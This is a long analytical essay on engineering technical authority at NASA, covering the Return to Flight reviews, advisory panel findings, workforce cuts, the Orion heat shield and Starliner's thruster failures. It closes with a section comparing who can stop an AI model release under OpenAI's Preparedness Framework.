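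Waiting was also more useful in 2009, because engineers had specific questions that a few weeks of tests could answer. The decision on 20 February moved the planned launch from 27 February to 11 March, a delay of only 12 days. In 2006, nobody knew when a safer ramp would be ready, and managers believed they needed a flight to learn more about the old one. But the 2009 valve delay could have become much longer, because a Soyuz launch would have blocked Discovery from about 14 March to 6 April. The shuttle also had only nine flights left before its planned retirement, so the board risked disrupting the schedule by waiting.

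Griffin had also left by the time the second review met, and Scolese was acting Administrator. Harwood (2009), in *NASA officials poised for shuttle launch date debate*, notes that Scolese and Gerstenmaier would run the review and could have proceeded despite objections. The accounts of the meeting do not say how Scolese affected the result, so they do not show whether a former dissenter was more willing to listen. Coats, the center director who had reassigned Camarda in 2006, also opposed the launch this time, which suggests that the change of engineering directors had not stopped people at Johnson from objecting.

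In 2006 Griffin overruled two members of a board that otherwise agreed with him. In 2009 the objectors outnumbered the launch's supporters, so NASA could hold the flight without giving one technical authority the last word. It is encouraging that Gerstenmaier accepted a result he had argued against, but we can learn little from the case about what happens when a single chief engineer refuses and everyone else wants to launch.

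Two procedures from the 20 February meeting are worth copying. Gerstenmaier never cut discussion short to save time, and he let each group confer before asking for its vote, so that engineers did not have to decide alone in front of a hundred people. However, he discussed the schedule just before they conferred. It would be better to collect the technical votes first and explain the consequences of waiting afterward.

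## Checking from outside whether the authority works

The engineers who kept Discovery on the ground in February 2009 could see that their objections had counted. Congress and the public rarely see whether objections count, because most disputes about risk end in meetings they don't attend. They rely on a few outside bodies that can talk to NASA staff and read its documents. These bodies have been judging NASA's safety reforms since before shuttle flights resumed after the Columbia accident, but they can only advise NASA and have no power to hold a launch.

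### The task group's test

Administrator Sean O'Keefe began arranging the first outside check in April 2003, four months before the CAIB reported. He asked Thomas Stafford, a retired Air Force general and former Apollo astronaut, to assess NASA's plans for flying the shuttle again. In July NASA chartered the Return to Flight Task Group, with Stafford and the former shuttle commander Richard Covey as co-chairs. Its members came from universities, industry, government and the military.

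The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) had to judge whether NASA had met the *intent* of the 15 recommendations due before the next launch. It relied mainly on data from the shuttle program and called its report "strictly advisory". It declined to say whether the next flight would be safe, because accepting the remaining risk was NASA's job.

Judging intent instead of wording has advantages. Tests prompted by the CAIB showed that the catchers for the bolts between the boosters and the external tank had a safety factor of 0.956 instead of the required 1.4, so they weren't strong enough even for the loads engineers expected. NASA redesigned the catchers and qualified the new ones when it could have tried to qualify the old ones, and the task group ruled that this went well beyond the CAIB's intent.

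The task group applied the same test to the tank project. The project had met the debris limits it was given, but those limits turned out not to match what the orbiter could withstand. The task group therefore ruled that NASA had not met the intent of the recommendation to stop the debris.

Other verdicts depended on the standard each member applied. The members agreed about what the kits for repairing the heat shield in orbit could do, but disagreed about how much testing a repair needed before it counted. Only a slim majority ruled against NASA on repair (Return to Flight Task Group, 2005, executive summary).

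### A verdict on a plan

To meet R9.1-1, which covered the technical authority, NASA only had to produce a plan. But the shuttle stayed grounded for more than two years, so NASA had time to begin carrying out the plan, and the task group could look at some early results.

| Part of the plan | What the task group found in June 2005 |
|---|---|
| Independent technical authority | Consistent with the CAIB's intent, but some responsibilities were unsettled and some warrant holders would not be in place before the flight |
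| Headquarters authority over safety staff | Deliberately not consistent with the CAIB's intent, because NASA kept the center directors in charge of their safety offices |
| Integration of the whole shuttle | Uneven, with better analysis but gaps in systems engineering |
| R9.1-1 as a whole | Intent met |

NASA passed R9.1-1 because it had a "mature plan", although one of the plan's three parts contradicted the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB). Anyone who read only the final score would have counted it among the 12 successes and missed the contradiction.

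According to the report, shuttle managers approved about 99 percent of the money spent on shuttle safety work before the reform. Under NASA's new definition of independence, they would still approve about 70 percent, mostly for contractors' safety work. The change did protect the centers' own safety staff, but the task group overstated it when it wrote that NASA had removed funding decisions from the program.

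The task group also found opposition inside NASA. Some safety staff thought they were losing power, because certain standards and waivers would move to the technical authority. The centers argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters. Within months of the plan passing, Michael Griffin began replacing it by moving technical authority into the centers' engineering departments. He had his own reasons, but the change gave the centers much of what they had asked for.

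Even if a plan survives, an outside reviewer can learn little from it about how people will use it. The reviewer can check that it names the official who may refuse a waiver, and that this official has a budget and a separate boss, but not whether the official will refuse when a launch is days away, or whether the refusal will stand. When the task group closed R9.1-1 on 8 June 2005, no shuttle had yet flown under the warrants. The chief engineer and the safety chief voted no-go a year later, under a different design of the technical authority.

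The task group seems to have understood this. It called the plan a first iteration, suggested that NASA develop ways to measure the independence of its safety staff, and asked the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to keep reviewing the changes. Anyone who commissions a similar check should probably schedule a second one to follow the first serious dispute.

### Seven members who were not satisfied

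Harwood (2005) reports in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* that seven of the 26 members published a much harsher view alongside the main report. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, these members, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), agreed that the improvements were real but argued that the item-by-item verdicts gave too favorable a picture of an effort with weak leadership and too little rigor, by which they meant keeping to established standards of work.

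Some of their examples matter a great deal for an authority whose main power is over requirements and waivers. In February 2005 the tank project still had many open items from its design certification review, and it announced that it would list them in a "Verification Limitations Document" so that it would not need any waivers. Listing the gaps was better than hiding them, but if a project doesn't request a waiver, the warrant holder can't easily refuse it one.

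Requirements often came late, too. Teams built hardware and ran tests before anyone had written down what the results had to show, and some requirements stayed unwritten so that nobody could fail to meet them. NASA chose the sensors for inspecting the orbiter in flight before it knew how small a hole they had to find. On 11 July 2005, two days before the launch date then scheduled, the requirements document still had blanks for the resolution the sensors needed.

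The seven blamed much of this on unrealistic launch dates. Their table lists 15 successive dates for the flight, including one set before the accident, and the target was never more than a year away. Engineers told the seven that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known they had two years. Yet the full task group ruled that NASA had met the intent of the recommendation on schedule pressure, because its new tools and procedures should prevent undue pressure.

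An outside check can also change the behavior of the people it examines. NASA staff sometimes submitted their evidence early and asked what it would take to pass. Crippen and colleagues thought NASA may have been wrong to promise to carry out all 15 recommendations before comparing them with other known risks. They argued that better cost control might have left money to remove dangers unrelated to foam.

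Covey was more positive. He told Kestenbaum (2005) that NASA was approaching risk appropriately and had to fly Discovery to learn some of what it learned. The seven also admitted that they had the benefit of hindsight, and they had chosen examples to illustrate their concerns. Still, several of those examples are documents and dates that others could check, and they are good evidence that a program can satisfy a reviewer while weakening the requirements that a technical authority depends on.

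### The standing panel

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP) can follow a reform for much longer than a temporary task group can. Congress created it in 1968, after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, to advise the Administrator on safety. According to NASA, its members hold quarterly public meetings, observe how the agency makes decisions, and talk to managers, employees and contractors. They therefore don't have to rely on evidence a program assembles for them. But the Administrator can ignore their recommendations, and the panel's main recourse is to repeat them in public.

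The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was worried about the technical authority in 2004. By early 2008 it was praising the new governance model, though it feared that the gains might not outlast Griffin. Its *ASAP 2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits NASA with "meaningful progress towards meeting the intent" of the panel's broader recommendations. The task group had also tested whether NASA met the intent of recommendations, and NASA can make progress towards that for years without achieving it.

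The panel's 2025 report, published in February 2026, was more anxious. It names four principles for a strong technical authority, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. Each suggests something to check:

- **Assured independence from cost and schedule pressure.** An outsider could check whether anyone who holds technical authority also answers for a schedule, as the chief engineer may in his second job as associate administrator.
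- **Consistent application of standards across programs.** An outsider could pick one requirement and compare how often different programs get relief from it.
- **Adequate resourcing.** The budget line for technical authority, which the White House tried to cut sharply for 2026, is an obvious place to look.
- **Sustained leadership commitment.** This is the hardest of the four to measure, but an outsider can at least see whether a new Administrator keeps the arrangement after it causes a delay.

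The first and third are close to what the CAIB wanted in 2003. The other two reflect what NASA has learned since then about running an authority across many programs and under several Administrators. The panel doubted whether NASA could keep up effective oversight of its commercial partners, given its changes of leadership, staff losses and uncertain budgets. It also criticized NASA for not declaring a mishap during the Starliner flight. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, was one of the seven who signed the minority statement in 2005.

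It is often hard to tell whether the panel's advice changes anything. The 2025 report concluded that NASA could not carry out Artemis III, then planned as a Moon landing, with appropriate margins of safety. It recommended that the agency consider spreading the mission's many "firsts" over several flights. Two days after the report came out, NASA announced major changes to the Artemis program, and Artemis III is now a test in Earth orbit. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that Administrator Jared Isaacman called the timing a coincidence, because NASA had been discussing the changes for some time. He may be right, but the panel gathers evidence throughout the year, so NASA could have heard some of its concerns before the report came out.

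### The staff losses of 2025

A technical authority needs people who understand the hardware well enough to refuse approval. GAO's *NASA* (2026), its annual review of the agency's major projects, found that NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants, or nearly 22 percent, in 2025. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *2025 Report on NASA’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) describes how the agency encouraged staff to leave. The government's personnel office offered deferred resignation in January 2025, and NASA gave its staff a second chance to accept in June and also allowed early retirement.

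By the summer of 2026, 25 of the 36 major projects had reported effects from the workforce cuts. The Orion capsule program had lost about 10 percent of its civil servants and the Space Launch System rocket program nearly 20 percent, according to Allwork.Space's *NASA Workforce Cuts Put Major Space Projects at Risk* (2026). NASA's personnel officials told GAO that the full effect was not yet visible because people kept leaving until January 2026. The officials had also identified skill gaps in critical areas such as aerospace, mechanical, electrical and computer engineering.

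ASAP expected NASA to have roughly 15,000 staff by the end of 2026, the fewest since 1960. GAO's figures imply a little over 14,000 before any new hiring.

These totals don't show how many of the people who left held technical authority or did the analysis for someone who did. The same percentage loss can have very different effects. If the losses are spread evenly, reviews may just take longer. But if most of a center's specialists in one field leave, the remaining engineer may have nobody to check a calculation with, and a program manager could easily argue that one worried person is mistaken.

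Staff shortages have done serious damage before. GAO cites Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, which launched a year late partly because critical positions were understaffed. NASA added about $132 million to the mission's development costs. Shortages in a technical authority might be harder to spot, because a project that goes ahead without a thorough review, instead of missing a deadline while it waits for an engineer's answer, may look healthy.

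NASA has started hiring again. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* reports that the agency plans to turn some contractor jobs into civil service posts, and that its new NASA Force program recruits technical staff for two-year terms that can become permanent. This could fill vacancies quickly, but it is less suited to replacing engineers who remember why a requirement exists. Someone hoping for a permanent job may also hesitate to hold up a launch.

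### Orion's heat shield

NASA was losing these people while it prepared to fly astronauts with a heat shield design that had already had problems in flight. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, the outer material of Orion's shield did not properly vent the gases that form during re-entry. The surface cracked in many places and lost pieces of char. NASA decided to use the same design on Artemis II, with four people aboard, but to bring the capsule back on a less severe path through the atmosphere.

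In January 2026 the NASA Office of Inspector General called this approach technically feasible but complex, and said it depended on a successful test campaign. The office also warned that the approach would not remove the heat shield risk for Artemis III. ASAP was more optimistic about Artemis II and noted progress on its readiness.

The decision resembles the one to launch Discovery in 2006, because NASA again flew a part with a known fault and tried to limit the consequences. But Discovery's crew could have waited on the space station if their heat shield had been damaged. A crew returning from the Moon has nowhere to wait, so the argument for flying had to depend much more on the tests and the gentler re-entry.

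One encouraging sign in the public record is that the extra heat shield testing delayed Artemis II and every later Artemis mission, which shows that the problem could change the schedule. But the inspector general's account of the technical decision doesn't include who objected, what evidence they wanted, or who answered them, so it is poor evidence of whether dissenters got a fair hearing. They may have persuaded NASA to do more tests, or NASA may have overruled them and flown anyway.

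Artemis II flew around the Moon and splashed down safely in April 2026. As with Discovery, the condition of the recovered heat shield is stronger evidence about the risk than the safe landing, especially if engineers wrote down before the flight how much cracking they expected.

### What an outsider should ask for

A visiting committee or a legislator's staff could learn more from a few records than from a description of the authority. The task group's experience suggests asking for the underlying records as well as the totals, because the tank project found a way to list its problems without adding any waivers.

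| Ask for | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers refused | How many requests the authority granted, refused or sent back, and what the program did after each refusal | Programs may stop asking, or leave requirements unwritten |
| Dissents filed | How high each one went, who ruled on it, whether that person had already taken a side, and what job the dissenter held a year later | Many objections end before anyone records them |
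| Launches delayed | Which delays came from an open technical question, and what people learned while they waited | Everyone may have agreed on the delay, so it may never have tested the authority |
| Budget lines | What share of the checking the program pays for, and how many technical authority posts are empty or shared with another job | A protected salary for the person who signs can hide program money behind the analysis |

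None of these measures has a correct value. An authority that refuses nothing for five years may be weak, or it may work so closely with programs that they fix problems before asking for a waiver. Interviews with engineers who recently left could help tell the two apart, because they know what happened and no longer need the agency's approval.

The outside reviewer should also choose some of the cases. Shuttle staff assembled the evidence packages that the task group judged, and the seven dissenting members complained that the packages relied on bulk more than accuracy. A reviewer could instead take the list of problems that were open a month before a launch, pick five at random, and follow each one from the first objection to the final signature.

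## Holding authority over a spacecraft that someone else owns

The thrusters on Boeing's Starliner would have been a good problem for an outsider to follow. Tests had raised doubts about them before the capsule first flew in 2019. NASA accepted the risk for the first crewed flight in 2024, then decided during that flight that the thrusters were too unreliable to bring its astronauts home. Technical authority was harder to exercise on Starliner than on the shuttle because NASA neither designed nor owned the spacecraft.

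### What NASA bought

After the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA paid Russia to carry its astronauts to the space station. The price eventually reached $90 million a seat, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (2026). In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion, to develop two different spacecraft. If one ran into trouble, NASA could use the other. Boeing has to absorb most of the extra costs of its spacecraft, Starliner, which SpacePolicyOnline put at more than $2 billion by 2025.

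Under these contracts, NASA sets the safety requirements, and the company designs and owns a vehicle that must meet them. NASA certifies that the vehicle can carry people and then buys flights as a service. NASA's technical authorities still rule on exceptions to its requirements, but they depend much more on the company for the information they need to decide.

| | Space shuttle | Starliner |
|---|---|---|
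| Who owns the vehicle | NASA | Boeing |
| Who chooses the design | NASA, with its contractors | Boeing, within NASA's requirements |
| Where engineers get their facts | NASA's own program and the contractors it directs | Data from Boeing, plus NASA's own tests |
| What NASA can do after a refusal | Order a change to the hardware | Withhold certification or its crew until Boeing finds an acceptable fix |

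Certification gives NASA a lot of influence over Boeing, which cannot begin regular crew flights without it. But certification comes at the end of development, when a refusal would mean that Boeing loses years of work and NASA loses its second spacecraft. The 2024 flight was also a test on the way to certification, so NASA could put people aboard before certifying the vehicle.

People in NASA's commercial program distinguish *insight*, the ability to see what a company is doing, from *oversight*, the ability to direct or approve it. An engineer with insight can notice that a test was too easy, but may not be able to order a harder one. Under a fixed-price contract, the company would have to pay for extra tests, so it has good reason to resist them. Before it signs, NASA should therefore settle what data it can see and what it can demand.

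NASA's last source of leverage is that it can refuse to let its astronauts board, whatever the contract covers. This power is strong but blunt, and using it just before launch, or with the crew already in orbit, is much more disruptive than rejecting a test plan years earlier.

### The risk NASA accepted before launch

Starliner's service module, the section behind the crew's capsule, has 28 small reaction control thrusters for steering and fine maneuvers. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the 2019 flight showed the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Qualification testing shows that a part will work in the conditions it will meet, so nobody had shown that the thrusters would work above those limits.

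Thrusters then failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman later said that the investigations often stopped before they found even the direct cause. The teams applied a fix or accepted the failure as an "unexplained anomaly". The shuttle program had closed its foam anomalies in much the same way.

Better evidence would have required changes to Boeing's tests and instruments. According to New Space Economy's unsigned summary of the later investigation, the ground tests used active cooling to shorten the wait between runs, which kept heat from building up as it does in space. In flight, the thrusters could fire for as little as five milliseconds, but the capsule recorded their pressure too infrequently to capture such short pulses. Engineers therefore mistook damaged thrusters for faulty sensors.

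*Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* describes two more problems found shortly before the crewed launch, a helium leak and a "design vulnerability". SpacePolicyOnline says teams discovered the vulnerability by chance, because the rocket had to go back to a processing building for another reason. It was probably the flaw that New Space Economy describes in the system for leaving orbit, which was supposed to work after any two failures but was certain to survive only one. The flaw had been there since early in development, and the program accepted the exception for this flight.

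The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) raises a similar question about the separate thrusters on the crew module, the part that returns to Earth. Someone had waived the requirement for how many failures these thrusters must tolerate, apparently without flight or qualification data to justify the waiver. The panel is outside NASA but has access to its meetings, and it still could not tell how the decision was made. The technical authority may have agreed without evidence, or the program may have bypassed the authority.

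NASA also accepted the risk from the service module thrusters without resolving the doubts about heat. The investigators concluded that this mischaracterized "the severity and operational impact" of the danger.

The schedule made those doubts harder to resolve. Over a five-year period before the crewed flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, or about two thirds of the time. An eight-month thruster test begun in any of those months would have seemed to delay the launch, even though the launch kept slipping anyway. Engineers preparing the first shuttle flight after Columbia had faced the same problem. Starliner witnesses also described to investigators a belief that the commercial program's managers could succeed only if the capsule launched.

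### Five thrusters on the approach

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. As it neared the station, five of the service module's thrusters failed. The capsule could not dock in that condition because it could no longer move forward and the crew had less control over where its nose pointed.

The astronauts flew Starliner by hand, within 250 meters of the station, while the ground team test-fired the five failed thrusters one at a time, a technique they had planned before the flight. Four of the thrusters recovered, and Starliner docked.

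The investigators praised the decision to continue to the station in a partly disabled spacecraft, because backing away for another attempt or returning straight to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in more danger. Continuing was the safest choice by then, so the best time for a technical authority to use its power over the thrusters had been before launch.

Heat was a large part of the problem. A Teflon poppet inside each thruster controls the flow of oxidizer, the chemical that burns the fuel. The oxidizer made the Teflon swell, and heat and repeated firing squeezed it out of place until it partly blocked the flow. Some of the oxidizer also boiled, so even less reached the thruster. Helium, which pushes the propellant through the pipes, was also leaking from seven of the service module's eight manifolds, according to New Space Economy.

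### A summer of tests and arguments

NASA and Boeing spent about two months trying to find out whether Starliner could bring the crew home. Tests at White Sands in New Mexico reproduced the deformed poppets. But engineers could not quantify the risk that more thrusters would fail between undocking and the deorbit burn.

A SpaceX Dragon capsule could bring the crew home instead if they stayed on the station longer, which the station's managers could accommodate. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had wondered early on whether NASA would seriously consider this option, and later commended NASA for doing so.

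Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program were the more optimistic parties. Some of the people investigators interviewed thought that strong personalities in both presented the data too favorably, which made it sound like lobbying. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, later said that "other NASA entities in the decision process were not in concurrence". *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes him as adding that many employees believed the only aim was to find a way to bring the crew back on Starliner.

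The position of the technical authorities is less clear. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that they "had an appropriate voice in the process", but its account omits what the chief engineer or the safety chief recommended and whether anyone filed a formal dissent. The technical authorities may have been among the entities Precourt had in mind, along with the astronaut office or the station program. Without their recommendations, it is hard to tell whether they led the opposition or joined it once the evidence was strong.

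It was also unclear which decisions were made in which meeting. A mission management team under Boeing's direction assessed the data, and then a NASA board in the commercial program asked for more analysis. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return. Technical teams said they did not have enough time between meetings to evaluate the data. Interviewees remembered yelling, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

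Like the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, some people felt they had to show Starliner was unsafe. This time NASA treated the missing knowledge as a reason to stop, and in August it decided to bring Starliner back without its crew because it could not establish how likely further thruster failures were.

The capsule landed in New Mexico in September. On the way down, one of the crew module's thrusters failed, leaving only one for that direction of control. If that had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. The safety panel took the failure as confirmation that NASA had decided wisely, but Starliner landed safely, and the fault was different from the one NASA was worried about. The failure is better evidence that nobody understood the spacecraft well enough to trust a reassuring estimate.

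### What the investigators found

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate. Its members finished in November, and NASA released their findings on 19 February 2026. For the part on how NASA and Boeing made decisions, they relied on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to working engineers. The Space Review lists three root causes, and none of them is a broken part:

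- NASA took a hands-off approach early in the program, so it did not gain enough data and knowledge about the spacecraft to accept it as a service.
- Boeing did too little systems engineering and integration during design, so the thrusters operated outside the range for which they had been qualified.
- The commercial program's desire for two successful companies led it to accept greater risk.

The first is the most important for a technical authority. Isaacman said that NASA's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the knowledge to confidently certify a spacecraft to carry people. An official can have full formal power to refuse but not know when to use it, as with the foam strike in 2003. The problem was worse on Starliner because another organization had the most detailed knowledge. According to New Space Economy, some NASA engineers felt that Boeing shared data selectively and left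 them out of important discussions.

A well-informed authority could have caught the second cause by comparing the test temperatures with those expected in flight. The third is harder to guard against because it began as a sensible safety argument. With two spacecraft, NASA is less likely to be left without a way to reach the station, so someone could push for Starliner in good faith, believing it made astronauts safer overall. But the benefit would come later and go to the whole program, while Wilmore and Williams would bear the risk. A technical authority should judge the risk to that crew first and leave the value of a second company to whoever makes the final decision.

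Much of the published criticism concerns Boeing, the commercial program's managers and NASA's senior leaders. Isaacman said the failures of leadership went all the way up to the Administrator, who in 2024 was Bill Nelson. None of the three root causes names the technical authorities. That does not clear them, since NASA's rules require their agreement before anyone accepts a risk to human life. The useful question is what they did about the thrusters before launch:

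| If the technical authorities... | Then the authority mainly lacked... | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| agreed that the risk was acceptable | Knowledge, or enough skepticism | Access to the company's data, and money for independent tests |
| objected, and a senior official overruled them | Power, or a persuasive case | A written reason for overruling them, and a hearing before someone who has not taken a side |
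| never received a proper request | A reliable procedure | No launch while a waiver lacks a named owner and supporting data |

Giving a stronger veto to people who had already agreed would change nothing, nor would better data if managers were ignoring the objections. An organization investigating a similar failure should therefore find out who agreed, and on what evidence, before it redesigns anything.

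### The mishap that nobody declared

When NASA released the findings, about 20 months after Starliner's thrusters failed, it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious class. The class includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also any mishap that costs at least $2 million and most cases where a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. A NASA research plane that landed in Houston with its wheels up, injuring nobody, was also Type A. Isaacman said Starliner had exceeded the cost threshold by a factor of 100, which would be about $200 million, and that he was not comparing the flight with the shuttle disasters.

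In its report on 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel mainly criticized NASA for not declaring a mishap, or the less serious *high-visibility close call*, while the flight was still under way. The panel concluded that this had contradicted the intent of NASA's own rules and caused confusion about who owned the risk, SpaceQ reports. NASA had been more willing to use such a label before, when it designated the problems on Starliner's first uncrewed flight a high-visibility close call, according to NASA's update on the review of that flight.

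A declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. Instead, much of the work in the summer of 2024 took place in meetings led by Boeing or the commercial program, both of which had a strong interest in showing that Starliner could finish its mission. Precourt thought an early declaration would have "dramatically improved" communication about who had the authority to decide on the crew's return and how they would make that decision.

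That may be too optimistic, because the safety office would still have needed Boeing's data and the same weeks of tests. But it could have asked what the safest way to bring the crew home was, which is a more neutral question than whether Starliner could be shown to be good enough. People would then have been more likely to compare Starliner with Dragon than to keep working until the answer was yes.

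The panel recommended that NASA rewrite its rules to clearly require a timely declaration for any anomaly affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft. The requirement would be most useful if it were triggered by a physical event, such as losing control in any direction near the station, because managers would then not have to decide during a crisis whether to apply an embarrassing label to their own program.

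The panel also recommended that NASA change its spacecraft contracts to provide as much technical insight and safety oversight as its responsibility for the risk requires. It found that the "services contract" mentality had sometimes conflicted with NASA's duty to manage the risk of a vehicle still in development. Buying a service makes sense when the product is already proven, but Starliner was not, and NASA needed to question its thrusters in ways the contract was designed to limit.

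### Why the panel changed its assessment

In its report a year earlier, the same panel had presented Starliner as a case study in good safety culture. That report is hard to reconcile with the panel's later one or with the investigators' findings.

| Subject | The panel's report on 2024 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | NASA demanded proof that the return was safe | Some interviewees felt they had to prove that it was unsafe |
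| Senior leaders | The Administrator and his deputies stayed closely engaged | Isaacman described too little engagement by senior leaders |
| Decision-making | A cogent process with a strong safety culture | The panel found confusion over authority and who owned the risk |

The dates explain part of the difference. The panel signed its first report on 25 January 2025, before NASA appointed the investigators. Its members had observed flight readiness reviews and spoken with NASA's leaders, which would have taught them a lot about how the agency reached its final decision. The investigators interviewed people at every level, including some from the daily meetings where tempers were worst. People tend to behave better in a formal review with outside observers than in daily technical meetings.

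The first report mainly assessed whether NASA chose the right way to bring the crew home, while the second focused more on how a developmental spacecraft had reached orbit with so many open problems and what NASA should have declared once it got there. The first report included some of the same criticism, noting the unclear roles and the unexplained waiver, and predicted that investigators would find ways to strengthen risk management.

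Isaacman had an obvious interest in distancing himself from his predecessors, and he could choose how to present the findings. But he was sworn in on 18 December 2025, after the investigators had finished, so the change of Administrator probably doesn't explain what they found.

The panel was probably right about the final decision but too generous about how NASA reached it. The panel had seen the dispute end cautiously, so the process looked healthier to it than it had felt to the engineers involved. An outside reviewer who attends only the last meetings can easily make this mistake, and confidential interviews soon afterward would help correct it.

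### Whether the authority worked

Technical authority arguably worked, because Wilmore and Williams did not fly home in a spacecraft whose risk nobody could measure. Boeing and people in the commercial program wanted to use Starliner, but the disagreement reached NASA's leaders, who chose caution even though it embarrassed the agency and its contractor. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the investigators called the mission "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety". In 2003, by contrast, NASA's managers stopped the inquiry into possible damage to Columbia before they knew enough to have a real choice.

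One objection is that NASA's decision in August to keep the crew off Starliner came very late. NASA had known about the heat problem since before 2019, and thrusters had failed on both earlier flights. It still let the crew fly in June, despite the same doubts. They were then in serious danger during the approach to the space station, and escaped it partly because four thrusters started working again.

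By the second decision, five more thrusters had failed and tests had shown NASA how. But refusing had also become much easier. The crew could come home on Dragon, and the parts of the test that needed people aboard were complete once Starliner had docked, so NASA could refuse to use the capsule for the return without giving up those results. Refusing before launch would have further delayed a program that was already years behind, and left it without a crewed test.

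The second reading seems stronger to me. The return decision shows that NASA could act on doubt when it had a good alternative, which is an improvement on 2003. But a technical authority is supposed to act on doubt even without one, because most launch decisions are made with no second spacecraft available. The pre-launch decision was the harder test, and NASA failed it, whether the fault lay with the technical authorities or with the people who should have listened to them.

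Organizations can make early refusals easier by preparing the alternative in advance. Before launch, NASA could have agreed on how many thruster failures would rule out a return on Starliner, and planned to return the crew on Dragon if that many occurred. It could also have scheduled time for a long thruster test. None of these steps requires anyone to predict which part will fail.

### What NASA has changed since

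A week after releasing the findings, Isaacman replaced Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, and Steve Stich, the manager of the Commercial Crew Program. Their deputies took over temporarily. Bowersox retired, and Stich moved to the program developing lunar landers with SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA's announcement did not link the changes to Starliner, although Isaacman had promised "leadership accountability" the week before.

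The panel's recommendation on contracts applies to those landers too, because NASA is again relying on companies to develop vehicles for its crews. In his published reply to the panel, Isaacman promised to reconsider when the agency should build something itself, buy it or pay for it as a service. He also wants to rebuild NASA's engineering skills, which addresses the investigators' first root cause, though the staff losses of 2025 will make that hard to do quickly.

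Isaacman set three conditions for flying another crew on Starliner. NASA and Boeing must understand and correct the technical causes, the propulsion system must be fully qualified, and NASA must implement the appropriate recommendations from the investigation. He also declined to keep announcing target dates that the program would miss.

On 28 September 2026, NASA and Boeing said that Starliner-1, an uncrewed flight, would launch no earlier than December and that astronauts would not fly until 2028. They want at least a year to study the results before putting people aboard. This is a large change for a program that had spent most of five years within six months of a launch.

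Boeing has changed the helium seals on the next spacecraft. Engineers traced the crew module's thruster failure to corrosion from leftover propellant, and Boeing now flushes that propellant out, according to Space.com's *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*. But not all of the changes will be tested on Starliner-1, and NASA does not know when it can certify the vehicle.

Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's programs in low Earth orbit, wants the 2028 flight to be a routine four-person crew exchange rather than another test. That makes the uncrewed flight more important, since it may be the last chance to try the repaired thrusters in space without risking anyone. Before December, while neither NASA nor Boeing knows the results, the technical authorities could write down which ones would rule out a crew.

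## Finding out who can stop an AI model release

NASA publishes rules that specify whose agreement a launch needs. Companies that release frontier AI models publish rules too, usually in a *safety framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for, the safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides on release. The companies write their own rules and can change them. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, and OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own.

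### OpenAI: advice to the chief executive

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the company's decision-making roles. The *Safety Advisory Group* (SAG), a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and safeguards for each model the framework covers, judges the remaining risk, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

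OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. None of these stops a release by itself. OpenAI's leadership may decide without the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

Suppose that a week before a release, testers can still get around the safeguards on a model that could help criminals break into computer networks, and the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive can hold the model, limit it to a few customers, or release it as planned. At NASA, releasing it as planned would lack a required concurrence, so somebody senior would have to overrule the objection. At OpenAI, the decision doesn't need the SAG's agreement, although the company documents the group's reasoning.

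OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. To stay longer, a member who frequently objects therefore depends on the goodwill of the leaders who hear those objections.

The SAG has more influence over how OpenAI classifies a model. It decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. A model that reaches the *High* threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development. The shuttle program kept flying with its foam problem partly by choosing mild labels for it, so it makes sense to have people outside the product team do the labeling. But the rule that lets leadership decide without the SAG has no exception for labels.

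Only the board has power over the chief executive's decision. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the board's safety committee has had the authority to delay launches since 2024. The framework promises the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require its approval before a release, so the committee's influence depends largely on how early it hears of a dispute. The board can withdraw a model after release, but this does not undo what people have already done with it.

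OpenAI may have replaced Appendix B, so it is worth checking for a newer version. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label.

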